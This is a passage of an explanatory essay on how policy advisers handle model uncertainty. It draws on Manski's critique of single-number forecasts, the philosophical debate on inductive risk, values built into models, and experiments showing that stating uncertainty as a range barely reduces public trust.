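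In many of the 300 futures, however, even all the projects together were not enough. Kalra and colleagues called the first three projects "no-regret", but had compared them only with other ways of increasing supply. Repairing leaks or raising prices might have been cheaper, and the team recommended studying such measures next. All 300 futures also relied on the same model of the water system, so an error in its equations could affect every result. The saving is a projection, and nobody will know before 2040 whether ten projects were enough. In a follow-up study, the World Bank's *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019), some of the same analysts used similar methods to test SEDAPAL's drought plan.

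The same approach could add a row to the epidemic table. The government might start with strict measures, collect data on delays, and relax the measures if the data favour model A. If this policy lost 25 under model A and 40 under model B, its largest regret would be only 5. The policy would work only if the data arrived quickly and the government was willing to change the measures.

### Incredible certitude

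Officials can use these rules only if their advisers tell them how uncertain the results are, and advisers often don't. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed American laws. In March 2010, it predicted that President Obama's health care reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its 25-page letter did not mention any uncertainty about that figure, and newspapers largely reported it as fact.

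The figure was a small difference between much larger ones. The insurance provisions alone were expected to cost $940 billion, so if they had cost 15% more and nothing else had changed, the saving would have disappeared. For the following decade, the same office gave only a "broad range" of savings, between a quarter and a half of one percent of national income. Manski points out that uncertainty does not suddenly begin after ten years.

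He explains the problem with what he calls the law of decreasing credibility: the more an analyst assumes in order to reach a conclusion, the less reason there is to believe it. Suppose that 60% of patients are willing to join a trial of a treatment, and that it works for 70% of them. Nobody has tested it on the other 40% of patients. What we can conclude about all patients depends on what we assume about that untested group:

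| Assumption about the untested patients | Success rate among all patients |
|---|---|
| None | 42% to 82% |
| It works for 50% to 70% of them | 62% to 70% |
| It works for them exactly as in the trial | 70% |

The last row gives the most precise but least credible answer. The law holds because a stronger assumption rules out more possibilities, so it has more ways to be wrong. A weak conclusion is enough for some decisions but not others. If the existing treatment works for 40% of all patients, the new one is better even with no assumption about the untested group. If the existing one works for 60%, the choice depends on an assumption, and the people making the choice should know that.

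Manski also criticises researchers who avoid the dilemma by changing the question. They estimate an effect credibly for the group their data cover, although the government needs to know the effect on a different group.

People usually defend single-number forecasts by saying that politicians demand them. In a story that Manski says may be apocryphal, an economist offered President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski answers that surveys show most people can give sensible probabilities when asked, and he sees no reason to think politicians are less capable. A better argument for the budget office's single figures is that both parties accept them, whereas each party might quote the end of a range that it preferred. Manski admits that it is tempting to leave this arrangement alone, but he expects someone to expose sooner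 or later how poorly supported the figures are, and thinks the office would do better to act first. He doesn't have direct evidence that Congress would make better decisions with ranges.

### How much evidence is enough

An adviser who reports that "model B is right" has also made a value judgement, according to a 1953 argument by the philosopher Richard Rudner. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that we would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

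The loss table shows the same thing in numbers. Wrongly acting on model B costs 15 and wrongly acting on model A costs 20, so the probability needed to act on B is

15 / (15 + 20) = 3/7

The threshold depends entirely on the losses, and these depend on how officials weigh different kinds of harm. Suppose they consist of the following:

| Policy | If A is right | If B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate measures | 10 health + 10 economic | 50 health + 10 economic |
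| Strict measures | 5 health + 30 economic | 10 health + 30 economic |

Someone who gives health twice as much weight gets losses of 30 and 110 for moderate measures, and 40 and 50 for strict ones. The threshold falls to 10/(10 + 60), or about 14%. Two ministers could therefore agree that model B has a 30% chance of being right and still disagree about what to do.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let others decide what to do. A scientist can't foresee every use of a result, and no single threshold for accepting it would suit them all.

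Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability means accepting that the probability is correct, which raises the same problem again. Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in 2000, using studies of whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat livers showed tumours. Counting them increased the risk of needless regulation, while excluding them increased the risk of harm to people. By the time anyone calculated a probability, these decisions were already part of the data. Modellers face the same difficulty. The Imperial College team, for example, could hardly have attached a probability to every choice behind CovidSim's 940 parameters.

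Jeffrey's advice is still right for the last step, because ministers are accountable for weighing health against income and modellers are not. But following it can't remove values from the earlier steps, so modellers should record the choices that could change the decision and say which error they were trying to avoid. Douglas adds that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but that wanting a conclusion to be true is never evidence for it.

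### Values in the choice of model

Erica Thompson, who named the hawkmoth effect, argues in her 2022 book *Escape from Model Land* that experts' backgrounds shape what they put into a model, and that the model then shapes which policies people consider. In an article about the book, she gives the example of climate–economy models. They include assumed costs for carbon capture, a technology she describes as still undeveloped, but no costs for persuading people to change their behaviour. A government that uses such a model to find the cheapest way to cut emissions may therefore get a plan with a lot of carbon capture and no attempt to change behaviour.

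In *Models and Mathematics*, a 2023 interview in American Scientist, she describes a similar effect in epidemics. If a politician asks what can be done, modellers will naturally answer with the measures their model can represent. She considers this reasonable as long as the politician has other sources of advice, and she recommends using a wider range of models for contested decisions.

The economist Peter Dorman strongly disliked Thompson's book. In *Escape from Muddle Land*, he accuses Thompson of "radical subjectivism", the view that every model is true within its own assumptions and nobody outside them can criticise it. He replies that some models are better than others by standards that apply across social and intellectual divides, and that arguments based on reasoning and evidence are better than those based on a feeling of insight.

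Dorman is right about the standards, but Thompson doesn't seem to deny them. In the interview, she says that we can trust tomorrow's weather forecast because of its past success, a standard anyone can apply. Connor Chung, who reviewed the book favourably for the London School of Economics, quotes her warning that "there is equally a problem in trusting models too little". Dorman's criticism is stronger where nobody can test the models against outcomes. Consulting a wider range of modellers may reveal assumptions that a narrow group would miss, but it doesn't show which are right. To judge that, officials need evidence about each assumption, though evidence can't settle those that are moral choices, such as how much weight to give future generations.

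### Whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust

Many officials and scientists fear that the public will trust them less if they admit how uncertain their results are. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, people read a short text about unemployment, global warming or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a number, some also saw a range, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement.

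Across the four online experiments, ranges reduced trust in the numbers by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and had no clear effect on trust in the people who produced them. Vague statements reduced trust in the numbers by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in those people by 0.21. In the fifth experiment, readers of a live BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% alone, with the word "estimated", or with both "estimated" and a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Neither addition significantly reduced trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

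In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the test early in the Covid-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries, and found a similar pattern. They also showed people in Britain a real model forecast that about 591 people a day would die in the following week. Some were shown only that number, and others also saw the range, 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source.

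People who saw the range did not consider the forecast any more uncertain than people who saw only the single number did. They may have kept their trust because they learned little from the range. In one of the 2020 experiments, people rated a number as about equally uncertain whether its range was half or twice the original width. A ministry that publishes a range may therefore also need to explain what it means, for example that deaths could be nearly double the central forecast.

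Other research mostly agrees that admitting uncertainty has a small effect on trust in the source. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect. But most of the studies used fictitious communicators, so they may not show how people react to a minister they already dislike. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) found that admitting uncertainty reduced trust among people who already agreed with the evidence and increased it among people who did not.

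Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility, while reporting disagreement among experts slightly reduced it. Teams with different models may therefore keep more trust by publishing a joint range than by publicly defending competing estimates, provided the range reflects their disagreements.

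*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment in which people heard a government representative describe how well a Covid-19 vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well than stated. Trust generally fell, but it fell less when the representative had expressed uncertainty at the start. A confident forecast may therefore reduce trust in a government more in the long run than an uncertain one, at least when the forecast turns out to be wrong.

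### Being trusted and deserving trust

All these experiments measured whether people trusted a number or its source, not whether that trust was deserved. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that governments should not simply try to increase trust. She argues that people should trust those who are honest, competent and reliable, and distrust those who are not. Kerr and colleagues similarly distinguish the communicator's trustworthiness from the audience's trust, but their survey could record only how trustworthy the source seemed.

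On O'Neill's view, a fall in trust is sometimes good. Someone who learns that a forecast of 591 deaths a day could be wrong by several hundred ought to rely on it less. People trusted the budget office's $138 billion figure more than the evidence justified. A better experiment would test whether people rely more on accurate forecasts than on inaccurate ones, and whether stating the uncertainty helps them tell the difference.

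O'Neill also stresses that people need information they can use to judge for themselves. A minister announcing strict measures could publish the loss table, the 3/7 threshold and the reasons for thinking that model B is at least that likely. Someone who thinks model B is unlikely, or who gives more weight to lost income, could then see which number they would change.
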